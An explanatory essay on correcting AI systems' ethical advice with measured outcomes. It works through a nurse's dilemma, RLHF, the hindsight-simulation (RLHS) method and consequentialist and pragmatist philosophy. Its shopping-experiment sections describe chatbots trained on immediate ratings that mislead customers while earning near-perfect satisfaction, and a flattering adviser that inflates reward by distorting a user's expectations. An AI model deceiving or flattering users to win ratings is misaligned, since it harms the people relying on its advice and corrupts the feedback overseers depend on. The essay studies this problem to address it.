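# Using measured welfare outcomes to correct the ethical advice of AI systems

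## What it means to judge ethical advice by its results

Ethical advice is advice about what someone ought to do when people's interests or claims are at stake. Judging it by its results means treating what happened after someone acted on it as evidence of whether it was right. This idea has become a technical proposal because people now ask AI systems ethical questions, and the companies that build these systems can use data to change them. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its Claude models and found that in roughly 6% of them people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. The company sorted these conversations into nine domains, including ethics, by their most prominent topic, so a moral question about a job may well have been counted as a career question.

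Suppose a nurse finds that a colleague has falsified a drug record, but she does not know why. She asks an AI system whether she should report it, and it advises her to do so.

If she works in the UK, *The Code* (2015) of the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which regulates nurses there, requires her to keep records free of falsification and to take "immediate and appropriate action" when she learns that someone else has not. That wording leaves her some room to judge what to do and whom to tell. She also has reasons to hesitate. In *Dealing with professional misconduct by colleagues in home care*, a survey of nursing staff, 52% of about 237 respondents called it difficult or very difficult to raise a suspicion that a colleague was abusing drugs or alcohol.

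Patients have the most obvious stake in what she does. A false entry may cover up a missed dose or hide theft. *Workplace interventions for Finnish nurses*, an analysis of disciplinary decisions about substance use, found that a third of the decisions mentioned that unclear drug records had brought the diversion of drugs to light. According to the *Clinician Brief* from the CDC, the US public health agency, diversion can leave patients without pain relief, in the care of someone who is impaired, or with an infection from a syringe that a thief has tampered with. The agency lists a 2018 outbreak of 12 hepatitis C infections associated with a single emergency department nurse.

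The colleague may face prosecution and lose her registration, or she may get help with an addiction before an overdose kills her. She and the patients are third parties, meaning that the advice affects them but they took no part in the conversation.

Reporting a colleague's error also affects the nurse who reports it. For *Nurses' experiences of reporting the medical errors of their colleagues*, Namadi, Alilu and Habibzadeh (2024) interviewed 22 hospital nurses in Iran. Some described boycotts and revenge. Colleagues called one nurse a snitch for reporting a dose given at the wrong time, and another left clinical work after testifying that a colleague had hit a patient. Others felt pride and satisfaction at having protected patients. Because the sample was small and chosen for variety, the study shows what can happen to nurses after they report, but not how often it happens.

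Three months later, someone could ask the nurse how satisfied she is with her life and whether she would report again. They could also find out whether the colleague is still working or has entered treatment, and count infections and complaints of untreated pain on the ward.

### From advice to a changed model

Outcome data are anything that someone measures after a person has acted on advice. To correct a model with them, a developer would need a loop of six steps:

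1. The model gives the nurse its advice, which is to report.
2. She decides whether to follow it. Many people do follow such advice: about three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had, according to Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*.
3. She acts. A written report to the ward manager that afternoon is a different act from a remark in the canteen a month later, though both count as following the advice.
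4. Results follow for her, for the colleague and for patients, some within days and others only after an inquiry.
5. Someone measures those results, for instance by sending her a questionnaire after three months.
6. The developer pools the measurements from many such conversations and changes the model, so that it more often gives advice of the kind that turned out well.

Much of the feedback that developers use comes from before step 3. It consists of immediate ratings, which users give at the end of the conversation, before acting on the advice. On Claude's website, for example, every answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

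Judgements of this sort enter a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text. People then compare pairs of its answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices. The preference model gives each new answer a score, called the reward, and the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model to increase that score. The language model then produces more of the kind of answer that people tend to pick. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also train on material generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, but that human feedback still has a central role. They add that most preference data capture what people want in the short term.

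A rater who has not yet acted can only guess the outcome, and the advice may influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in a mock online shop. They asked 200 participants to buy a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could learn a product's features only by asking a chatbot, which they rated from 1 to 5 straight after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second, hindsight rating (a judgement of the same advice by someone who knows its results, real or simulated). Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

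A chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 at first and 2.65 in hindsight, with a regret rate of 64%. The other chatbot was trained on ratings collected after the researchers had simulated the result of each purchase. It scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 in hindsight, with a regret rate of 23%. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who saw only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers.

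This is good evidence that later information can expose advice that seemed fine at the time. It does not carry over directly to the nurse, because a television either has 8K resolution or does not, and the shopper knew beforehand that this was what mattered. No one routinely collects the later information in cases like hers, either. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts do not show how people acted after receiving guidance, and suggests follow-up interviews as a promising way to find out.

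### Three kinds of outcome data

Wellbeing scores are the most familiar kind. They are meant to measure welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person, though philosophers disagree about what this consists in. British official surveys use four standard questions, set out in the Government Statistical Service's *Personal wellbeing harmonised standard* (2020). One is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which respondents answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Statisticians label answers from 0 to 4 as low and 9 or 10 as very high. The other questions are about how worthwhile people feel the things they do in their lives are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. Our nurse's answers could plausibly improve on "worthwhile" and worsen on "anxious" in the same week.

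The way people are asked also affects the ratings they give. In one large British survey, people who answered face to face gave lower ratings on average than people who answered by telephone, and the Government Statistical Service advises against comparing scores from different modes. A developer who used a chatbot to ask the questions could not directly compare the answers with national figures.

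Harm reports are statements that something bad has happened, such as an infection, an injury or an act of retaliation. They can come from people other than the user, so they are one of the few ways a patient's account might reach a developer. But they depend on somebody being willing to speak up, and the nurse was unsure whether to do so. If the AI system persuades more nurses to report, the number of recorded incidents may well rise at first, even while patients become safer.

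Regret is a person's statement that she wishes she had acted otherwise. Sharma and colleagues found that some users had sent personal messages drafted by Claude, then came back to the conversation to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers could analyse only single transcripts, so they missed any regret that a user did not type into the same conversation. For the nurse, regret could follow either choice. Some of the nurses whom Namadi and colleagues interviewed had suffered for reporting an error, and others described feeling guilty because they had kept quiet.

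### Why ethics is short of ground truth

In arithmetic and programming, developers have a ground truth, a standard for marking a model's answers right or wrong. For example, they can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. They cannot mark ethical answers this way, so they have more use for measured welfare outcomes.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of marking in training. For mathematics, software compares the model's answer symbolically with the known solution and awards +2.5 for a match and −1 otherwise. The set-up has no such software for moral questions, so the model being trained estimates whether an answer satisfies criteria written into the dataset. A confident yes earns +2.5, an uncertain verdict −0.5 and a detected violation −1. The top reward is the same in both cases, but for moral questions it depends on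 one model's opinion about whether the answer meets those criteria.

Those criteria need a source. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that reliable moral labels are hard to produce because people reason from different moral frameworks and biases pervade the data. A professional code would settle part of the nurse's question, but people write and revise such codes. The NMC (2026) has announced a public consultation, planned for September to December, on a new draft of its Code, the first such review in more than a decade. Judging whether the new draft is better than the old one requires a standard other than the Code.

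Another possible substitute is the quality of a model's arguments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) observes that moral reasoning lacks the rule-based checks available in other fields. The researchers had a small language model argue 156 dilemmas from classic novels, compare its own arguments in pairs and learn from the winners. The model became more consistent. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options reversed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. But its judgment did not improve by the measures they used. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided with whoever told the story about as often as before (45.3% of cases, then 44.0%). The study tested only one small model, but the result illustrates the difficulty with any standard that a model can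 meet by sounding right.

Outcome data are attractive because they come from outside the conversation. For example, whether a patient gets an infection does not depend on how persuasive the advice was.

### What a single result leaves open

Suppose the nurse reports, and three months later she rates her life satisfaction at 4, down from 7. Before anyone changes the model because of this, they need to know whether the advice caused the drop, whether the result was good or bad overall, and whether a good or bad result shows that the advice was right or wrong. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

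The nurse might have reported anyway, because the Code supports reporting or because a friend told her to. Her score might also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the record. To show that the advice made the difference, we would need to know how she would have fared without it, and her questionnaire cannot measure that.

Even if the advice did cause the drop, the drop is only part of the result. Patients on the ward may now get their pain relief, and the colleague may be in treatment or out of work. One nurse told Namadi and colleagues about a co-worker who kept mixing incompatible antibiotics. After a written report, managers moved the co-worker to a clinic. The move was safer for the ward's patients and more comfortable for the co-worker, but it left the remaining nurses short-staffed. Whether that was a good result overall depends on whose gains and losses count, and how much.

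Even if the result was bad and the advice caused it, it takes a further step to conclude that the advice was wrong. The NMC's guidance for employers includes a case of the reverse, in which a harmless result did not excuse the conduct. In *Concerns about putting patients at risk and falsification of records*, a colleague reports that a nurse recorded hourly observations of a patient while playing on an office computer. The patient came to no harm, but the NMC still treats the case as one for immediate referral. The reason may be that false records are wrong whatever follows from them, or that they do harm often enough to make the practice dangerous. On the second explanation, results still decide the matter, but over many cases rather than in this one.

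That disagreement leads to four views of what outcome data can prove. On one view, results are the right standard, so if advice to report leaves people worse off overall than the alternatives would have, it is bad advice and the model should stop giving it. A more cautious view is that results test ethical judgements without defining them, so a run of bad results would be a reason to suspect a mistake in the case for reporting, such as too much faith in how hospitals treat those who report. Others hold that duties and rights do not depend on measured welfare, so if the nurse owes her patients honest records, she still owes them that however low her welfare scores are later. And some would use results to detect harm but not to train the model, so a cluster of miserable nurses should prompt an investigation but never be used as a reward signal.

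## The view that results are the right standard

Consequentialism, one of the main traditions in moral philosophy, supports judging ethical advice by its results. It is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its consequences. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, treats happiness as what is valuable. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and he defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Henry Sidgwick later defined right conduct, in *The Methods of Ethics*, as whatever produces the most happiness on the whole, counting everyone whose happiness the conduct affects.

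By this standard, the advice to report was right if reporting produced more total happiness for the patients, the colleague and the nurse than any other option she had, such as speaking privately to the colleague first. The nurse's drop in life satisfaction three months later would count against the advice, but the benefit to a ward of patients who now get their pain relief could easily outweigh it.

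Sidgwick also explained why such a standard needs evidence. He thought people's inherited beliefs about which conduct makes for happiness were so vague and uncritically formed that they stood "in continual need of further empirical verification". He noticed that people already reason from results in much of life, as when they draw on their own and other people's experience to choose a profession or decide whether to marry. A utilitarian, on his account, applies the same method to moral rules. He estimates the pleasure and pain that would follow from keeping a rule and from adopting its proposed replacement, then compares the totals.

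An AI company could in principle do this with much better evidence than Sidgwick had. Suppose ten thousand nurses ask the same model about a colleague's records, and those who go straight to the ward manager fare worse than those who go to the hospital pharmacist first, as do their patients and colleagues. If the company has ruled out other explanations for the difference, a consequentialist would see no reason to keep recommending the ward manager, because that would put a rule above the people it is meant to serve.

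Mill gives a reason to listen to people who have lived with the results. He argued that only people who have felt both of two pains can say which is worse. A hindsight rating meets only half of this condition. The nurse who reported knows what reporting was like, but not what those three months would have been like if she had kept quiet.

### Why a consequentialist may want an adviser that follows rules

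Consequentialists have long held that judging conduct by its results doesn't require calculating the consequences of every choice. On this view, a model need not work out the consequences afresh in every conversation and recommend whatever comes out best. Sidgwick pointed out that the end that makes conduct right need not be the end people consciously aim at. If people produce more happiness by acting from other motives, a utilitarian should prefer those motives. Mill likewise thought that people should desire virtue "disinterestedly, for itself".

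Peter Railton (1984) gave the two ideas separate names in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. Subjective consequentialism is a decision procedure in which you try, whenever you face a choice, to determine which available act would do the most good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is a criterion of rightness under which an act is right if it would in fact do the most good of any available act. Someone can accept the criterion and still reject the procedure. In an emergency, for instance, there may be no time to calculate. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve, so he does better to ask without deliberating.

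Habits like these sometimes lead people to act wrongly. A person who has trained himself to help at once will occasionally rush in when a moment's thought would have shown him something better to do. Railton holds that this person may still be right to acquire the habit, because he would act rightly even less often without it, and nobody can learn to be quick only when quickness helps. But Railton still counts the mistaken acts as wrong. He imagines a husband, Juan, who pays for an extra trip to see his unhappy wife when the same money would have done more good as a donation towards a village well. Juan acts wrongly, but he may still have the best character available to him, because a less devoted Juan might grow cynical and do less good over his life.

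A model that advises nurses has similar reasons to follow a rule such as "take a falsified record to someone with the authority to look into it". It receives only the nurse's account, and a frightened nurse may describe the facts in a way that favours silence. If the model calculated the consequences each time, any such slant would directly bias its advice.

This affects what a developer should correct. If one nurse reports and everyone ends up worse off than if she had not, then reporting was wrong in her case by Railton's criterion, but the model may still be right to give the next nurse the same advice. The developer needs to compare whole policies of advising over many cases. Counting successes would not be enough because, as Railton notes, the size of the gains and losses matters too. Advice that makes nine nurses slightly miserable and prevents one outbreak of hepatitis C could well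 be better than advice that leaves all ten content.

Sidgwick was cautious about changing moral rules. He saw ordinary morality as a mechanism that no philosopher could have created, and he thought a utilitarian should generally conform to it while helping to improve it. A developer who shared his caution would not drop the rule "report falsified records" after one bad set of survey results.

Railton's distinction, however, makes it harder to use results as ground truth. He separates the conditions that make an ethical theory true from the conditions in which people do well to accept it. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity for failing to follow Immanuel Kant's duty-based morality. Consequentialists in that world would have good reason to become Kantians, even though consequentialism would still be true. Similarly, good results are evidence that giving the advice did good, but advice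 can do good without being true. If the model exaggerated the nurse's legal duty and more records were accurate as a result, the exaggeration would score highly.

### How hindsight simulation works

Liang and colleagues, who ran the mock online shop, have formalized a version of this view in their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). They start from the idea that the value of an assistant's answer often lies in what happens when the user acts on it. They do not present the method as a theory of ethics.

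They divide time into two phases. The user talks to the AI system until time $k$ and then acts for $N$ further steps. Her utility is a discounted sum of rewards:

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the user does, and $r$ is how good that step is for a user with preferences $\theta$, which the AI system does not know at first. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. If it is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much. The sum begins when the conversation ends, so it does not include how pleasant the conversation was.

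Nobody can observe $U$ at that moment, so someone has to estimate it. The foresight value is the utility that the user's own beliefs lead her to expect. The hindsight value replaces her beliefs with those of a world model, an AI system that simulates what happens next:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

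$EU(s,z)$ is her expected utility if the world is in state $s$ and her state of mind is $z$. In the foresight value, her state of mind affects both what she will do and, because her beliefs $b$ depend on it, how well she expects that to go, whereas in the hindsight value it affects only what she will do. The beliefs $P^W$ belong to the world model, and a developer can keep the adviser from influencing them by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

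Suppose, for illustration, that reporting is worth +1 to the nurse if her managers protect her and −1 if they do not, and that the true chance of protection is 50%. Reporting is then worth 0 on average, while asking her union for help first is worth 0.3. An honest adviser tells her the odds, so she plans to call the union and expects 0.3. If a flattering adviser instead tells her that managers nearly always protect people who report, she puts the chance at 90%, plans to report, and expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

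If the developer trains on her expectations, the flatterer scores 0.8 and the honest adviser 0.3, even though the flatterer has talked her out of the better option. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. A world model would instead simulate her decision using its own odds, regardless of what the adviser told her. Those odds need not be exact. If it puts the chance of protection at 40%, reporting scores −0.2 and the honest adviser wins.

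In the shopping experiments, one round of the method goes like this:

1. A program sets the scene. It draws a type of product, three options with a price and eight features each, and a customer with one absolute requirement. The chatbot can see the table of features, but the customer cannot.
2. The customer, played by a language model, asks the chatbot which option would suit, and the chatbot answers.
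3. The customer buys one of the three options or nothing.
4. The world model reveals the result, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
5. The customer does the same at a second store and then, knowing how both visits turned out, picks the store with the better service.
6. The researchers store that choice as a preference. After collecting 10,000 of them for training, they adjust the chatbot so that it gives more answers of the preferred kind.

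Training on immediate feedback leaves out step 4. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, made the customer's decisions, simulated the results and gave the feedback, so no human took part in the training loop. To compare the model's preferences with people's, Liang and colleagues showed ten of the scenarios to 30 participants each. The model's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten. That is reassuring for shopping, but in a moral dispute such a match would show only that the model's preference is the same as the majority's.

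Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the feedback has to look. If the evaluator sees only the first $N$ steps, the estimated difference in utility between two advisers can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards for a single step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 when the evaluator sees nothing of the future, as in ordinary RLHF, and about 0.09 when she sees 50 steps. The proof assumes that the steps she sees are the ones that would really happen. It also depends on the discount, which shrinks distant harms until they hardly matter. Sidgwick's definition of right conduct contains no such discount. If the nurse's colleague dies of an overdose after two years, a utilitarian has no obvious reason to count the death for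 less because it came late.

### What the shopping experiments found

Liang and colleagues scored the advice by its "true utility" to the customer. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase fails the requirement scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a small chatbot, after reinforcement learning. The customers were simulated, and satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

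| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, results simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The customers gave almost perfect ratings to the chatbot that served them worst. The third row matters for the argument about ethics because the small model simulated results less accurately than the large one, yet training on its simulations still removed most of the damage.

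The study with human participants used a newer small chatbot, Llama-3-8B. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the version trained on immediate feedback and ten used the version trained with hindsight. Immediate ratings did not show the difference between the two versions, which appeared once buyers learned what they had bought.

True utility averaged −0.16 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for the hindsight-trained chatbot. Leaving the shop with nothing scores 0, so people who used the first chatbot would on average have done better not to buy anything. People's immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot also correlated with how well it had served them, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

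Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Still, the study covers only ten small decisions. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, and they were not spending their own money.

One benefit carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues gave the shopping chatbots standard tests for made-up facts, without further training. The hindsight-trained model scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.44 for the original and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate feedback. Training a model not to oversell televisions might therefore also make it less likely to tell a nurse that reporting is painless. The effect on sycophancy, here the tendency to change an answer to suit a user's stated preferences, was much smaller. The hindsight-trained model changed its answers in 66.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% for the original.

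The paper also includes a case where the method fails. A customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot tells the customer that only A qualifies. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain. The feedback covered only the product the customer bought, so it could not reveal that B also qualified and cost less. Liang and colleagues tested a fuller version in which the evaluator learns about every option. The nurse can't get that feedback in real life, because if she reports, she won't find out how a quiet word with her colleague would have gone.

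### From televisions to a falsified record

The shopping experiment has a table that records which products meet the buyer's need, and the world model can take the result from it. No such table exists for the nurse's case. To build one, someone would have to find out whether her colleague is stealing drugs, whether patients are going without pain relief, and how her managers treat people who speak up. These are questions of fact, so a consequentialist can fairly call not knowing the answers a practical problem. Liang and colleagues say that complicated situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

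The requirement is harder to supply. In the experiment, the researchers decided that the customer must have 8K resolution and would like a low price, and they based the scoring rule on that. In the nurse's case, someone has to decide what counts as a good result, and consequentialists disagree about this. Mill counted only pleasure and pain. Railton thinks this is a mistake because people also care about what they actually do and are. His list of goods includes happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty. He would weight these goods and add them up, but he doesn't specify the weights.

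Suppose the ward manager deals with the thefts quietly and never tells the patients that they missed doses. A simulator that adds up pleasure and pain might score this higher than full disclosure, because the patients are spared the worry, while one that gives weight to knowledge and respect might score it lower. The two simulators could predict exactly the same events and still train a model to give opposite advice.

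The formula for utility is also narrower than either philosopher's standard. It adds up only the user's rewards, so patients count only as far as the nurse cares about them. A developer could add terms for other people, but would then need to know how those people fared.

A less obvious gap is that the formula holds the user's preferences fixed. The shoppers wanted 8K resolution both before and after they spoke to the chatbot, but ethical advice often works by changing what a person cares about. If the model persuades the nurse that loyalty to colleagues comes first, she may be satisfied with her silence even after learning how it harmed the patients. Hindsight would correct her beliefs about what happened, but the model would still have influenced how she judges it.

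A simulator's own assumptions can also mislead. Suppose the earlier numbers still hold, but the world model was trained on many stories in which whistleblowers fare well, and it puts the chance of protection at 90%. Reporting now scores 0.8 in the simulation and calling the union scores 0.3. The developer would train the model to send nurses to managers who protect only half of them, and the model could earn its reward without flattering anyone.

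Liang and colleagues respond to worries about inaccurate simulators by arguing that the world model's errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting her expectations. Their experiment with the smaller simulator supports this. The argument is a good response to the worry about flattery but a weaker one to the worry about bias, because errors can be independent of the conversation and still all be in the same direction, as they would be with the cheerful stories. The smaller simulator's mistakes were also about facts in a table, which the researchers could use to check them.

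A consequentialist can add that every alternative, including immediate ratings, also relies on guesses. Even a professional code rests partly on somebody's view of what happens when nurses follow it. Sidgwick admitted that comparisons of pleasure and pain are usually rough and uncertain, but he could find no substitute for them. People can at least check a simulator's forecasts. If it predicts that managers protect nine in ten nurses who report, a survey of nurses who have reported could show that the forecast is wrong. People also don't need a complete theory of the good to agree that infections, untreated pain and overdoses are bad.

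This is a convincing defence of using results to improve forecasts, but a much weaker defence of using them to correct the weights. No survey could show that a simulator gave respect too little weight, because the developer already needs the weights to turn the survey's answers into a mark. Railton himself decides what has value by imagining two lives that differ in one respect and asking which one well-informed people would prefer. He expected this method to produce only a tentative list.

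## The view that results test ethical judgements without defining them

Pragmatists, philosophers who judge ideas by what happens when people act on them, think that experience can correct how much weight people give to different considerations, as well as their forecasts. Someone who acts on a judgement about what matters may find that the thing she valued matters less to her than she expected, or that she had overlooked something more important. Pragmatists treat that discovery as evidence against the judgement, but they do not define a right judgement as one that has good results. Similarly, a high temperature is evidence of an infection, but a patient can have either without the other.

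The usual name for this kind of test comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that there should be "different experiments of living" and that people should prove the worth of different ways of life in practice. He didn't want anyone to ignore custom, which is evidence of what other people have learned from experience and so has some claim to deference. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or their conclusions may not suit someone in different circumstances. The nurse could reasonably treat her professional Code as a good starting point that may not have been written with a ward like hers in mind.

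Mill also limited these experiments to ones people make at their own risk, in things that "do not primarily concern others". The nurse's choice concerns her patients, so under this limit she may not keep quiet just to find out what silence is like. Testing advice about duties to other people therefore requires more than Mill's individual experiments.

### What Mill's breakdown was evidence of

Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, uses Mill's life as the main example. Mill's father raised him to carry on the work of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, who held that pleasure is the only good and that only its quantity matters. Levine, in *John Stuart Mill, Stoic*, describes how Mill read Bentham in 1821 and made reforming the world his aim. Mill came to equate his own happiness with achieving this aim.

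This worked for several years. Then, in the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for happened at once. His answer was no, and he felt he had nothing left to live for. He describes the moment in *Crisis In My Mental History*, a chapter of his *Autobiography*. According to the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, he began to recover after reading the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel.

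Anderson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Bentham's account of the good has implications for how a life should go. If pleasure is all that matters, and a person has learned to take pleasure in everyone's happiness, then working for that happiness should satisfy him.
2. Mill gave the account a serious trial. He had grown up with it, believed it and organized his life around it.
3. The trial went badly. When he imagined complete success, he found that he did not care.
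4. Bentham's account gave him neither an explanation nor a remedy. He could see that he lacked pleasure, but not why his life's work had stopped providing any.
5. He recovered by cultivating feeling and imagination. He came to think that some pleasures are higher than others, and on Anderson's reading these are the pleasures of recognizing that something is beautiful, noble or dignified. With this view he could make sense of both the breakdown and the recovery.
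6. He therefore had a reason, drawn from experience, to prefer the new account to Bentham's.

Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes the standard Anderson applies. Under this standard, an account of the good must give a person a way of understanding herself that is "personally compelling" and "capable of explaining and resolving her predicament".

The evidence against Bentham was Mill's informed reassessment. Mill knew what he had been aiming at, noticed in 1826 that it no longer moved him, and could later say what had been missing. A wellbeing questionnaire that year would have shown that he was miserable, but this would have been weak evidence against Bentham because anyone can be miserable for a while. Mill himself described his mood that autumn as one that everybody occasionally falls into.

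Mill did not conclude that he had been wrong to work for reform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that he never gave up the utilitarian tradition, though he became critical of Bentham's psychology and more interested in feeling and culture. It is also debatable how much of Bentham's theory his breakdown refuted. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that higher pleasures are compatible with hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, and that people can trade the quality of a pleasure against its quantity, as they do with wine. If he is right, Mill's experience counts against Bentham's version of hedonism, but a better version could still be true.

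### Value judgements as hypotheses

Mill's crisis tested an idea of the good life, whereas the nurse wants to know what she owes other people. The American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) used the same method for both kinds of question. Anderson's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, roughly summarises his account of value judgements as "try it, you'll like it". On this account, a value judgement is a prediction that if you act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and you will value them. You test it by acting that way and finding out whether you do.

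Dewey's standard demands more than pleasure. Fuerstein, in *Democratic Experiments*, interprets Deweyan "satisfaction" as a considered endorsement that takes other people's views into account. To endorse a value in this way, a person must understand what living by it involves, what means this requires, and how it affects the other things she cares about.

Dewey also had an answer to the problem of weights. He imagined a man who usually cares more about price and durability than style when buying a suit, but now needs one for job interviews. He formed his old priorities for other occasions, so he has to work out how much style matters this time. Similarly, the nurse may always have put loyalty to colleagues above paperwork. If she learns that a patient spent the night in pain because of a false entry, she may decide that accurate records matter far more than she had thought. She can reach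 that conclusion without a formula if she understands what happened and is willing to reconsider.

Dewey thought that claims of right come from the demands people make on one another, and he did not define right conduct as whatever promotes the good. He thought people need principles that everyone can reasonably accept for settling those demands. He recognized three independent sources of evidence about what to do: a person's own reflective desires, other people's claims on her, and the approval or disapproval of observers. None automatically overrides the others. If the nurse kept quiet and felt content, her contentment would not cancel a patient's complaint.

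New regrets and complaints therefore count against a principle, but Dewey did not accept them uncritically. Some regrets come from old habits that resist change, and some complaints are unreasonable. If the colleague was stealing painkillers and resents being caught, her resentment is a poor reason to stop advising nurses to report.

Dewey thought that even well-confirmed value judgements are provisional, because circumstances change and nobody knows how the untried alternatives would have turned out. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, adds that Dewey believed such judgements could be true or false in a pragmatic sense without there being any specifically moral facts. A developer who accepted this could still label some of a model's answers as mistaken, but would have to treat the labels as findings that later experience might overturn.

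### What the test would ask of AI advice

Anderson's standard and Dewey's method together suggest four conditions that a person must meet before her verdict on the advice counts for much:

1. She acted on the advice, and understood the reason for it. Mill thought that people who let others choose their plan of life need no faculty except imitation. If the nurse reported only because the AI system told her to, she has tried out obedience to the system rather than the principle behind its advice.
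2. She understands what happened. This includes what became of her colleague and the patients, much of which the hospital may keep confidential.
3. She can compare what she did with alternatives. She may have kept quiet about something similar in an earlier job, or she could talk to nurses who chose differently.
4. She can say what she now thinks of the principle. This is more specific than saying how she feels, or even whether she would report again.

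Suppose that her life satisfaction has fallen from 7 to 4. How a developer should respond depends on her explanation, which the score does not include. She might say that she was right to report but that her managers then failed to protect her. This would be a complaint about the hospital, and perhaps a reason for the model to warn the next nurse and suggest that she contact her union first. Or she might say that she was too quick to treat a false entry as dishonesty, because the colleague had been covering for a broken dispensing machine, and that she now thinks people owe a colleague the chance to explain before reporting her. That would be a reason to reconsider the principle.

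A simulation would be a weak substitute for these interviews. In the podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), Anderson points out that people often regret decisions they made carefully and with all the information available. She concludes that deliberation is fallible, and more so when we only imagine deliberating about cases we will never face. A simulated nurse could produce a plausible reassessment, but it wouldn't come from someone who had lived with the decision.

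### Complaints and resistance as evidence

The test so far relies on the person who took the advice, which is an obvious weakness. In her later work on the abolition of slavery, Anderson gives a larger role to the people whom a moral rule harms. She regards moral principles as principles that everyone could accept, so it matters a great deal who rejects them.

White philosophers who opposed slavery often reasoned badly about how to end it. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but he proposed a slow emancipation that would have kept many people enslaved for decades, partly to spare slaveholders from ruin. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. She thinks argument alone rarely corrects such biases in powerful people, and that people with little power have to make it hard for them to carry on as usual. Enslaved people did this by escaping,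 breaking tools, walking off plantations and publishing testimony. Anderson takes every such act as a declaration that they did not accept the regime. She says a few objections would prove little, but organized protest by hundreds of thousands of people is strong evidence that a rule is unacceptable.

Abolition also tested specific predictions. Before emancipation in the British Empire, many people assumed that former slaves would work only enough to survive unless forced to do more. Fuerstein recounts Anderson's finding that wages were incentive enough. As he says, slavery's economic inferiority did not make it morally inferior. But the prediction had rested largely on a belief that Black people were naturally lazy, and its failure helped to discredit that belief. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines experiments with free labour in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States.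 In all three, the freed people helped decide what free labour would mean, and they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

Something similar could happen on the nurse's ward. Staff may keep quiet about colleagues who steal drugs because they believe that addiction is hopeless and that reporting only ruins a career. If several reported colleagues went through treatment and returned to work, that would undermine the belief and part of the moral case for silence. Staff could accept this without defining right conduct as whatever maximizes the number of nurses who return to work.

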